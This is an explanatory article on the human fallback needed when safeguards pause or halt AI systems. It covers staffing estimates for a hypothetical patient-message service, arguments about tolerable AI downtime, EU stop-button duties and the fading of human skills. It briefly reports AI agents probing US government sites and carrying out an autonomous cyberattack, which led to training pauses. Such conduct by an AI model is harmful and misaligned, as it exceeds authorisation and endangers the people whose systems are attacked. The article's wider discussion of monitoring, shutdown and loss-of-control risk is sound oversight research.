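# Human fallback when AI safeguards halt a system

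## How a pause hands work from an AI system to people

Many AI systems must stop when something looks wrong and leave the matter to a person. A self-driving car with a failed sensor pulls over and waits for instructions. A coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software on its own, asks before it deletes a file. In these pause-and-defer arrangements, an automated safeguard stops an AI system, or one of its actions, and passes the decision or the work to people. Those people and their tools and procedures form the human fallback.

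Stopping an AI system may prevent the harm it was about to do, but people must then do its work or let it wait. Some people think AI systems can stop often without much disruption. Others want operators to show that the fallback works before anyone relies on it, or want the system redesigned so that fewer decisions reach people. Much of the disagreement is about staffing, skill and time.

Handing work from an AI system to people depends partly on the difference between control and oversight, which policy documents tend to blur. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for acting before or during operation to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for governing a system or reviewing what it did. Some oversight does aim at prevention, such as an anomaly detector that alerts a person to odd behaviour, but the alert prevents nothing unless that person has some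 control to use. Manheim and Homewood write that human control requires attention, training and an adequate interface, among other things, and that it fails when skills decay or when harm arrives faster than a person can understand and react. Their example of a hidden assumption is a car that pulls over and waits, which presupposes an observer who will notice. If the car is making deliveries with nobody inside, there may be no such observer.

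### A message service with 1,000 messages an hour

Suppose a regional health service receives 1,000 messages an hour from patients. An AI reads each one and sends repeat prescriptions to a pharmacist, billing questions to a clerk, and reports of chest pain immediately to a nurse. A person would need six minutes per message to do the same job.

The service is imaginary, but real ones reach this size. At Kaiser Permanente Northern California, part of a large American health-care organisation, language-processing software labels patients' messages and routes them to assistants, pharmacists or physicians. In *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) counted 4,709,261 messages between April and August 2023, or about 1,280 an hour averaged over day and night. The American Medical Association's *Kaiser Permanente's AI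 approach puts patients and doctors first* gives a similar figure of about a million a month.

Six minutes is a round number between the averages measured for two similar tasks. In *The Impact of an Electronic Portal on Patient Encounters in Primary Care* (Ferguson, Fraser and colleagues, 2023), two physicians at an Ontario practice time-stamped 2,061 of their own messages and averaged 3.83 minutes on each. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, which covers 160,357 calls, nurses assessing patients by telephone averaged 7.6 minutes a call. Neither task is quite the same as the AI's job, and someone who only had to route a message, without answering it, might well be quicker than either group.

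### Escalation and full halt

The safeguard on this AI can pause its work in two ways. An escalation holds one message for a person to decide on while the AI keeps sorting the rest. A full halt stops the whole system, and every message goes to the human fallback until the AI restarts.

The number of staff needed is the number of messages that reach people each hour, multiplied by the minutes each one takes and divided by sixty. If the AI receives 1,000 messages an hour and holds 1% of them, ten an hour reach a person, and at six minutes each they take up all of that person's time. In a full halt, all 1,000 messages reach people, which creates 6,000 minutes of work every hour and requires 100 people. Both figures are minimums because they don't allow for breaks, busy hours or a backlog of unhandled messages.

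The 1% is an assumption, and it is optimistic for some kinds of message. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of AI tools on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged each message, and 8.2% of the messages were ultimately labelled as containing a hazard. A screen that caught 85.5% of those hazards flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages for a clinician to read. Another screen, which flagged a message whenever at least two tools did, caught 93.9% of the hazards and flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages.

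At those rates the imaginary service would need 73 or 88 people for its escalations alone, nearly as many as for a full halt. It should need fewer for an ordinary inbox, since Basu and colleagues excluded purely administrative messages, many of which are easy to sort. Newer language models have also replaced the ones they tested, and they did not measure staff time. At Kaiser the software labelled 7.6% of messages as emergent, meaning they needed expedited review. Holding only that share would occupy about eight people.

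| Messages that reach people | Per hour | People needed at 3.83 minutes each | At 6 minutes | At 7.6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, the basic escalation load | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 7.6%, the emergent share in Liu and colleagues | 76 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 72.9%, the first screen in Basu and colleagues | 729 | 47 | 73 | 92 |
| 87.8%, their two-tool rule | 878 | 56 | 88 | 111 |
| 100%, a full halt | 1,000 | 64 | 100 | 127 |

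Handling escalations and covering a full halt differ in more than headcount. The person who handles escalations does so every day, at a desk set up for it, while the rest of the system is running. This person receives only the messages the safeguard picked out, which are probably harder than average, so six minutes may be too few. A full halt brings in people who were doing other jobs. Most of the messages they receive are routine, but they have to open each one to find out, because the AI had been separating the urgent messages from the rest.

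### One pause, step by step

Suppose a monitoring program detects that the AI has begun to label messages about chest pain as routine, which triggers a full halt. Finding the cause may take a while. In *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care*, Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) describe a London intensive care unit that lost its clinical information system for eight hours. Patchy network loss and the lack of a general hospital plan delayed the initial diagnosis of whether the network or the main server had failed. Someone also needs the authority to call the halt. In *EHR Downtime*, its guidance on working without electronic health records, CRICO advises hospital staff to learn beforehand who makes that decision and how they will be notified.

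When the system stops, the AI will have read some messages but not yet passed them on, so staff need to know exactly which ones it finished. Hospitals call any period when their electronic records or linked systems are unusable "downtime", and they can schedule planned downtime for a quiet hour. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports on a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that warned every department and then shut its system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning. Staff issued 22 prescriptions during that time through a backup program. A safeguard that reacts to a fault can stop the system at any hour, including ten in the morning, which may be the busiest time of the day.

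Next, the hundred people need the messages, the patients' records, an account of what the AI had already done, and the reason it stopped. The London unit had arranged for staff to open an offline chart on any networked computer if the server failed, and to use printouts from designated backup machines if the whole network went down. *Contingency Planning* (2025) gives American hospitals and practices a checklist for this kind of preparation. It is one of the SAFER guides, which help health-care organisations assess the safety of their electronic records. The Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime* highlights some of the recommendations, including a stock of paper forms and a procedure for identifying patients correctly before, during and after the downtime. CRICO adds that whoever hands over a paper form should also explain it aloud.

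In the example, a person then spends six minutes reading, judging and routing each case, possibly with a colleague checking. CRICO recommends that peers verify one another's orders and calculations by hand where appropriate, which is sensible but takes up a second person's time. Cases can also wait as they pass from one person to the next. During the night-time shutdown, a prescription took 18 minutes and 40 seconds on average to carry out, and a nurse's confirmation alone took about eight minutes.

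Before the system restarts, someone has to judge that the fault is gone. The London plan provided for a controlled return to the electronic system. The message service might do something similar by first giving the AI a tenth of the messages and having staff check its labels, so the fallback would continue after the AI is running again.

The last step is to enter into the system what people did during the halt. If staff do not record which messages they dealt with, the restarted AI may route those messages again, and a patient could receive two different answers. Nurses and physicians interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* described writing on paper while the system was down, then slowly transferring everything into it after their regular shift. After a two-hour halt, the message service would have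 2,000 messages to account for. Assuming one minute per message, which is a guess, that would take about 33 hours of clerical work.

An escalation follows the same steps on a small scale. The AI holds one message it is unsure about, a reviewer sees the message and the reason for the hold, and the reviewer's decision ends the hold. Stepping in takes almost no effort because the reviewer is already working inside the system.

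### What a fallback depends on

Whether a fallback can cope depends partly on two quantities already in the arithmetic, how fast cases arrive and how fast people handle them. The arrival rate at the hour of the halt matters more than the average rate. Arrivals matter less if much of the work is deferrable, meaning that it can wait for the length of the pause without serious harm. In this service, somebody must look at each case to tell a deferrable question about next month's appointment from a report of chest pain, which can't wait.

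The third is how long people need to get ready. They have to hear about the halt, leave what they were doing, log in and remember how to do the job. Every minute this takes leaves another 17 messages unread.

The fourth question is how long the hundred people can keep going. An eight-hour outage like the one in London would take a full shift from all of them, or 800 hours of labour, and a ninth hour would require another hundred people. Meanwhile, the staff's ordinary work goes undone, and some of that may not be able to wait either.

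The last quantity is how well people do the work, which varies a good deal even when nothing has failed. In the telephone triage study, the share of calls that a nurse rated most urgent ranged from 11.5% at the lower quartile of nurses to 19.5% at the upper, probably because of differences in work schedules and in how nurses approach a case. If 8.2% of the service's messages contained a hazard, as in the Medicaid sample, its staff would have about 82 to find every hour, and each percentage point drop in their detection rate would let through almost one more an hour. Staff who hurry to clear messages in four minutes instead of six may also miss more hazards.

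### Why hospitals supply the evidence, and where the comparison is weak

Hospitals have long dealt with both kinds of interruption. Bedside monitors sound alarms that a nurse must answer or decide to ignore, which resembles escalation. Electronic record systems crash or go down for maintenance, and the whole staff switches to other methods, which resembles a full halt. Researchers have studied both in working wards. Planning for outages is also an established part of patient safety. *When healthcare systems go dark*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, asks that plans cover how staff will deliver, document and communicate care without electronic systems. Such guidance has begun to cover AI too, with new material on AI-enabled systems in the revised *SAFER Guides* (2025).

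An escalation only loosely resembles an alarm, however. A monitor sounds when a measurement, such as heart rate, crosses a limit, and the nurse can examine the patient directly. When an AI sends a request, the reviewer must decide something, such as whether to approve an action or where to send a message, and may have little information beyond what the AI supplies. Findings about how staff respond to alarms are therefore more relevant to whether people notice and react to a request than to whether they judge it correctly.

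Outages also differ from AI halts because a record system mainly stores and transmits information, while an AI may be doing the assessment itself. Clinicians who lose a record system still know how to assess a patient, and some of the information may be on paper. At the three Swedish hospitals in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, emergency staff normally wrote vital signs and urgent prescriptions on a paper sheet first, so much of their routine did not depend on the computer. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly*, an opinion article in the trade press, says that banks use AI to filter and score large volumes of cases before staff see them, and that the older manual routes have shrunk as a result. If this is common, the people who take over from a halted AI are less skilled at the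 work than hospital outages suggest.

In one respect, though, a hospital record outage is harder to handle than a halt of the message AI. When the AI halts, patients' records stay online and every message remains readable, whereas clinicians in a record outage may be unable to look up a patient's drugs or test results. How hard an AI halt is compared with a hospital outage depends on whether information or people who know how to use it are scarcer at the time.

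## The view that AI systems can safely be stopped often

In a short post, *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues for frequent halts. Uptime is the share of time that a system is available. Engineers often count it in nines, so one nine is 90%, two nines are 99% and three nines are 99.9%. Greenblatt is writing about future AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous, mainly in their most important uses, such as research and development and especially AI safety research.

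AI companies try to keep their best models available to customers more than 99.9% of the time. If they held dangerously powerful systems to the same standard, the people monitoring those systems could pause them for very few false alarms, so they would need to be nearly certain of a problem before stopping anything. That would make the AI harder to control. Greenblatt argues that research doesn't need such high uptime. If the AIs were shut down on one randomly chosen day every week, productivity would probably fall by not much more than a seventh, and 10% downtime would probably reduce it by not much more than 10%. Greenblatt thinks developers can likely tolerate losses of this size in exchange for safety.

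A company that accepted this view could stop its AI for a few hours or a day whenever something looked suspicious. It could also temporarily shut down some uses when the AI met conditions that its designers hadn't planned for. Greenblatt also proposes shutdown drills, partly to check that the shutdown process works and partly to find any unknown use of the AI that would fail badly without it. Software engineers already schedule short outages to find hidden dependencies of this kind. Google has deliberately taken down Chubby, an internal service that many of its other programs rely on, in quarters when it had no serious failure. These outages exposed programs that depended on Chubby too heavily.

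### How much downtime the argument allows

An uptime target of 99.9% allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, while a target of 90% allows 876. If each investigation requires a four-hour pause, there is time for two a year under the first target and 219, or about four a week, under the second. With only two pauses, people would have to guess which two events of the year most needed investigating. With 219, they could look into several events every week, even if nearly all of them turned out to be harmless.

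Ordinary breakdowns would use up some of the allowance, and they are more common than the 99.9% figure suggests. On its status page for 26 August 2026, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported 99.46% uptime over 90 days for the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude, or nearly 12 hours of downtime. Over a year at that rate, breakdowns would take up about 47 of the 876 hours, leaving room for 207 four-hour pauses.

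| Uptime | Downtime a year | Four-hour pauses that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% (five nines) | 5 minutes | 1 in 46 years |
| 99.99% (four nines) | 53 minutes | 1 in 4.6 years |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 8.8 hours | 2 a year |
| 99.46% (Claude interface, summer 2026) | 47 hours | 12 a year |
| 90% (one nine) | 876 hours | 219 a year |
| 85.7% (one day off a week) | 1,251 hours | 313 a year |

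Commercial customers have evidently tolerated availability below 99.9%, but some may not accept it for their most important work. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, looked at an earlier period when the same Claude interface was available about 99.05% of the time. In *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), it called that figure substandard for enterprises and warned that poor reliability may slow AI adoption in mission-critical applications.

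### Why research can wait

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that research can be postponed. If an experiment ends on Tuesday instead of Monday, the researchers usually lose only a day. Greenblatt adds that substitution effects may make the loss somewhat smaller than the downtime, presumably because people can do other useful things while the AI is off. The loss would be larger if a halt destroyed work in progress or if the AI took a long time to restart.

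There is good evidence that halting one kind of research work, model training, need not destroy anything. Training consists of a long series of small updates to the model's parameters, and engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy they can resume from. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) gives a short proof that a pause adds no error if the engineers save and restore the complete state. That state includes the parameters, the optimiser's momentum (its running memory of recent updates) and the position in the schedule that sets the size of each update. Each update depends only on the saved state and the next batch of data, and no updates happen during a pause. The resumed run therefore differs from an uninterrupted one only in the order of its data.

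An abrupt stop loses whatever work the run has done since its last checkpoint. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.98 hours across 23 runs that ended abnormally in a training operation with 504 graphics processors. If each of Greenblatt's 219 pauses lost that much, the year's total loss would rise from 876 hours to about 1,091, or from 10% to 12.5%. If the same 876 hours of downtime came as abrupt one-hour pauses, the lost work would nearly equal the downtime. Allowing time to save before a halt avoids most of this loss.

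Engineers can also reduce the loss by saving more often, although each save takes time. A standard formula puts the best interval between checkpoints at √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. M was 56.2 hours in the 504-processor operation. Adding 219 safety halts a year, or one every 40 hours, would cut the average time between stops to about a day. By the formula, engineers should then save roughly one and a half times as often, a fairly small adjustment.

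Large training runs already recover from more frequent interruptions than this. According to *GoCkpt* (2025), which proposes a faster way of saving checkpoints, the training of Meta's Llama 3 model was interrupted every three hours on average over 54 days, or more than 400 times. Most of these interruptions were presumably much shorter than a four-hour investigation, so they are better evidence that stopping and restarting loses little work than that long downtime does little harm. Training is also only part of research. An AI agent halfway through writing a program can probably resume too, if someone has saved its files and notes, but this evidence doesn't cover that case.

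OpenAI has shown that a leading company will halt research work, at least after a serious incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported in September that the company had stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months. The first halt followed the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its training, which OpenAI said it did to ensure the technology's safety. In September the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

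These halts fit Greenblatt's view in that OpenAI treated a delay to research as bearable. They are weaker evidence that frequent false alarms would be bearable, since both halts followed known incidents and two in three months is far fewer than four a week. An open-ended halt is also more disruptive than a four-hour one. If it lasted five weeks, it would use up nearly all the downtime that 90% uptime allows in a year.

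Whether a company will accept a 10% loss may depend on what its competitors do. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, but also that President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. A company that expects its rivals to keep going may believe that losing a month would mean losing its lead, even if every experiment survives. Greenblatt's productivity estimate doesn't include the effect of falling behind rivals, which would be smaller if competitors accepted similar downtime.

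### The same downtime in the patient-message service

One reader who replied to Greenblatt's post agreed with it about research AIs but not about everyday AI tools, and argued that people too often treat all uses of AI as one thing. The reader said everyday tools should probably aim for 99.99% or 99.999% uptime, because in some places even a short outage blocks a lot of value. Research AIs don't need that reliability, in the reader's view, and downtime there could even be useful, planned or not, because it gives people time to react.

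Software engineers normally set a different reliability target for each use. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, explains that engineers work with the people responsible for a product to decide how much risk of failure it can tolerate. For safety-critical systems, that tolerance is usually part of the product's basic definition.

In the earlier patient-message example, the AI could safely be off for very little time if nobody took over from it. The service receives 8.76 million messages a year, so at 90% uptime, 876,000 would arrive while the AI was off. Each four-hour pause would leave 4,000 messages waiting. Even if the AI cleared them all the moment it restarted, they would have waited two hours on average. That delay is fine for a billing question, but if 7.6% of the messages needed expedited review, as at Kaiser, about 300 of the 4,000 would be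 urgent.

Covering these pauses with staff would be expensive because the work is unevenly spread. At six minutes a message, 10% downtime creates enough work over a year to occupy an average of ten people around the clock. But the pauses come without warning about four times a week, and each one needs 100 people at once, so the service would have to keep 100 people available to use them a tenth of the time. By contrast, a research group whose AI stops doesn't need anyone to take over, because its experiments can wait.

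Drills would differ in the same way. Switching off a research AI for an afternoon means losing an afternoon of research. A drill at the message service needs all hundred people, because with fewer it would expose patients to the delays it is supposed to prevent. The drill would also have to test whether those people can do the work, and how well occasional practice preserves that ability is a separate question.

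Still, the four or five nines required for reading patients' messages need not apply to the AI itself. Patients need their messages read promptly, and may not care whether a person or an AI reads them. If a hundred capable people could take over within minutes, the AI could be off for 10% of the year while the service stayed available almost all the time. One nine, or 90% availability, might then be enough for the AI even here, but only because people would cover the rest of the time. Greenblatt's argument doesn't show that such a fallback exists, and doesn't need to when the AI is used for research.

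### The duty to stop in EU law

EU legislators have also treated stopping as a safe response to suspected danger, but without Greenblatt's limit to work that can wait. The relevant provisions of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, are *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 26* on the obligations of deployers (the organisations that use a system). Both concern high-risk systems, a category that covers a list of sensitive uses and AI in certain regulated products.

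Article 14 requires providers, who develop a system or place it on the market, to supply it in a form that lets people oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, or decide not to use it at all.

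Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. The word "may" means that a deployer does not need proof, so some suspensions will turn out to have been unnecessary. The article sets no uptime target or limit on how long a suspension lasts, and it makes no exception for work that cannot wait.

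Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amendments did not change the wording of either article. They allow the Commission to limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for some Annex I products where other EU product law protects people at least as well.

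Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. If the message service were a public authority and its AI counted as high-risk, a version that entered service in early 2027 could run until August 2030 before either article applied to it.

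Even then, neither article would require anyone to be able to do the AI's work after a halt. The "safe state" in Article 14 is a state of the system, so the message AI might reach it by holding every message without losing or misrouting any, even while a report of chest pain sat unread. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but only in their role as overseers. One well-trained person could meet the requirement and press the button correctly while 1,000 messages an hour kept arriving with nobody to read them. Article 26 leaves a deployer's other obligations under EU and national law in place, so any duty to keep the service running would have to come from those laws.

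## The view that human fallback must be demonstrated

Some researchers argue that a right to stop an AI system means little until people have shown that they can do its work, since a stop button doesn't provide anyone to take over. They don't think an organisation can assume that staff who once did everything by hand still can, because the AI now does the work that kept them in practice.

### How automation removes the practice a takeover needs

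The argument is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers of such systems automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. If they are out of practice, they may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

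Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. In the patient-message service, nurses who sorted messages before the AI arrived could probably take over for some time, but ten years later many of the hundred people in the fallback may never have sorted a full inbox.

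Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manually run plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. At the message service, 250 to 500 messages would pile up in that time, although sorting separate messages probably requires less preparation than controlling a plant.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so its crew must be able to keep it stable. For such systems, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

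Bainbridge drew on experiments with operators but did not measure how quickly they lose the ability to take over. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

### What overseeing AI agents may do to the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while approving the agent's actions, and the agent produces plans and text faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes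 its tests. Users also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives themselves, and newcomers may never learn the underlying skill.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect the AI's training. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads fluently, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next review harder. They don't claim to have observed this feedback loop.

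Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is indirect, such as programmers' own accounts of losing focus and an early study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from reviewing an agent's actions. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

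Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, group related actions into one review, and leave routine checks to software. Employers could enforce breaks, drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and keep reviewers separate from those who benefit when work is approved. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and send reviewers who miss them for a rest or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike the extra friction and that an employer could use data on reviewers' attention to rate their performance.

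Most of these remedies help only while the AI is running. Reviewers who catch every planted error can judge work the agent has already done, but in a full halt they would have to do the work themselves. The remedies that prepare people for a halt are regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. At the message service, each of the hundred people could sort messages by hand for an hour a week. Together they would handle about 1,000 of the week's 168,000 messages, or 0.6%.

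### Why a better AI can leave a weaker fallback

An organisation may let skills fade even if it foresees the consequences. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Skilled staff catch some of the errors the checker misses. A better checker misses fewer, so an extra hour of practice prevents fewer errors on an ordinary day, and the organisation pays for less practice. The paper expresses this declining benefit of skill as the condition ∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0, where *m* is the chance of missing an error while the checker works, *K* is human skill and *G* is the checker's precision.

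Their numerical example compares three checkers. In it, the organisation bears all the harm from every missed error, so the result doesn't depend on managers passing that harm on to someone else.

| Checker in Gan and Gan's model | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
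| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model and would change with a different assumption about the cost of practice. Studies of colonoscopy and aviation find that people perform worse unaided where automation is routine, but Gan and Gan note that those studies don't isolate the cause. In the model, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors over a long period that includes interruptions, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During the interruptions alone, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that looks only at its average results would have no reason to notice this problem.

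Staff in the model begin to relearn as soon as the checker fails, so the gap nearly closes after ten periods. But a plan to retrain people after a halt can't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they must begin with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the skill required. Stopping the AI permanently doesn't solve this either. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that the organisation may be short of skilled staff and have less confidence in human judgement.

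### The 72-hour test

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that oversight rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, and that staff need structured practice working without it. One proposed test of fallback is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. To pass, the institution could not rely on staff it plans to hire or train later, or on a quiet night.

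At the message service, 72 hours would bring 72,000 messages and 7,200 hours of work, enough to fill nine consecutive eight-hour shifts of 100 people each. If each person worked one shift a day, the service would need 300 people, and finding them all may be harder than bringing in the first 100.

Three days is a fairly arbitrary length, and some interruptions last longer. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned on 1 July. That model had been available for three days before the order, so few organisations can have depended on it, but a model that many rely on could be withdrawn in the same way.

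The proposed test has five parts, which its main example applies to a chemical plant:

- **Explicit triggers.** Staff restrict the AI to giving advice, or switch it off, when a condition on a written list occurs. The conditions include corrupted sensor data, a pressure close to its safety limit, and a conflict between the AI's recommendation and what operators can see for themselves.
- **Named authority to stop.** The operator at the controls may declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant technical team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off. Security staff investigate but cannot veto an urgent safety decision.
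- **A target time to safe manual control.** This is the time people take to bring the process to a stable state within its limits without AI. The plant might set a target of 30 minutes and then test it in simulations or drills.
- **A list of what disappears with the AI.** Operators would keep their control screens, wired alarms and written procedures. They would lose the AI's suggested settings, its summaries and its filtering of alarms.
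- **A staged return.** Engineers find the cause of the problem and check the data and models. The AI then gives advice while people continue to run the plant and compare their decisions with its recommendations.

The example then describes a distillation column that has used AI for about three years. The AI begins to push the column too hard, and staff switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer, partly because newer operators don't know the normal manual settings. The exercise is hypothetical, so it shows what a drill might reveal but not how often real staff would have this trouble. Such a plant would normally also have a separate emergency system that can make it safe within seconds. The message service has no equivalent, since the patients' symptoms continue whatever state the software is in.

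People have to make the right decisions as well as meet a target time. Gan and Gan suggest testing them on new cases, some with planted errors, and counting false alarms too, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. They measure sensitivity as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. With 5% false alarms, catching half of the errors gives a *d′* of 1.645, and catching 90% gives 2.926. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish these two levels, since the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25 at the lower one. The test isn't precise enough to detect the skill lost in one period of the model, so an organisation can show that its staff are capable today more easily than it can track a gradual decline.

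### Why people may not use the off switch

In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk to AI safety researchers, the risk researcher Tegan Maharaj argues that we should always have a working human backup. Without one, Maharaj says, the economic pressure against using an off switch is so strong that people probably won't use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that organisations that depend on AI for important work may find it increasingly hard to stop the AI, even if they keep the legal authority and physical access to do so. It adds that tested fallbacks would make stopping it easier.

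Suppose an alarm at the message service suggests that the AI is misrouting urgent messages. If the fault is real and the AI keeps running, it will misroute 1,000 of them before anyone finds out another way. A four-hour halt with nobody to take over would delay about 300 urgent messages. If the manager considers a delayed message as bad as a misrouted one, a halt is worthwhile only when the chance of a real fault is above 30%. A fallback that cuts the number of delayed messages to 30 lowers this threshold to 3%, ignoring the cost of staff. If one alarm in twenty is genuine, the chance of a real fault is 5%, so the manager should halt the AI at every alarm if the fallback is available and let it run otherwise.

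Outsiders have more reason to believe a company's promise to pause its AI if the company has demonstrated its human fallback. A company may sincerely promise to stop at the first sign of danger, but without a fallback it will have a strong reason to wait for more evidence when that sign appears. A written plan offers little reassurance because a company can write one whether or not the fallback works. A successful drill is better evidence because it shows that the company could stop its AI without serious disruption.

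Beyond drills, the safety requirements in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) prohibit a deployment from ever creating dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears, someone must restore the ability to shut down before the AI continues any safety-relevant work.

Maharaj's claim is plausible but doesn't cover every case. Research can often wait without a human backup, and a government can order a halt regardless of its cost, as it did with Anthropic's models. There may also be more basic obstacles to stopping. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the analysis pointed to a lack of legal authority or technical means. A tested fallback wouldn't supply either, and a company that fears losing ground to competitors may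 keep its AI running even with one.

### What one more drill is worth

The main objection to demanding demonstrations is that nobody knows the costs and benefits of one more drill, and both probably vary a good deal by sector. A four-hour drill at the message service would take 400 hours of labour. If it raised the share of hazardous messages that staff catch by five percentage points, they would catch about 16 more in a four-hour halt, assuming 82 such messages an hour. But the five-point gain is a guess, and the benefit may fade before a halt occurs.

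The objection is weaker against a first drill, which can reveal that there is no working fallback. Later drills mostly maintain skill, and their value depends on how often the AI stops outside drills. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. If the message service halted its AI four times a week, as 90% uptime would allow, its staff would hardly need drills. With two halts a year, they would need drills much more but would have fewer chances to use what they practised.

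Gan and Gan's model gives a rough cost for a minimum standard. Requiring staff to be able to catch half of all errors whenever the checker fails adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the best checker, it adds about 15%. An organisation can set such a standard without estimating how likely a rare failure is, which it may not be able to work out from its own records. Gan and Gan also say that the human reserve can be small or zero if decisions can safely wait or a second checker is available.

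Some regulators already require practice or proof without first establishing the exact value of each drill. Gan and Gan report that an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Shelby (2026) explains in *The AI Resilience Gap* that British financial firms must set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. This applies to services that use AI, although a firm could presumably comply by switching to another AI supplier.

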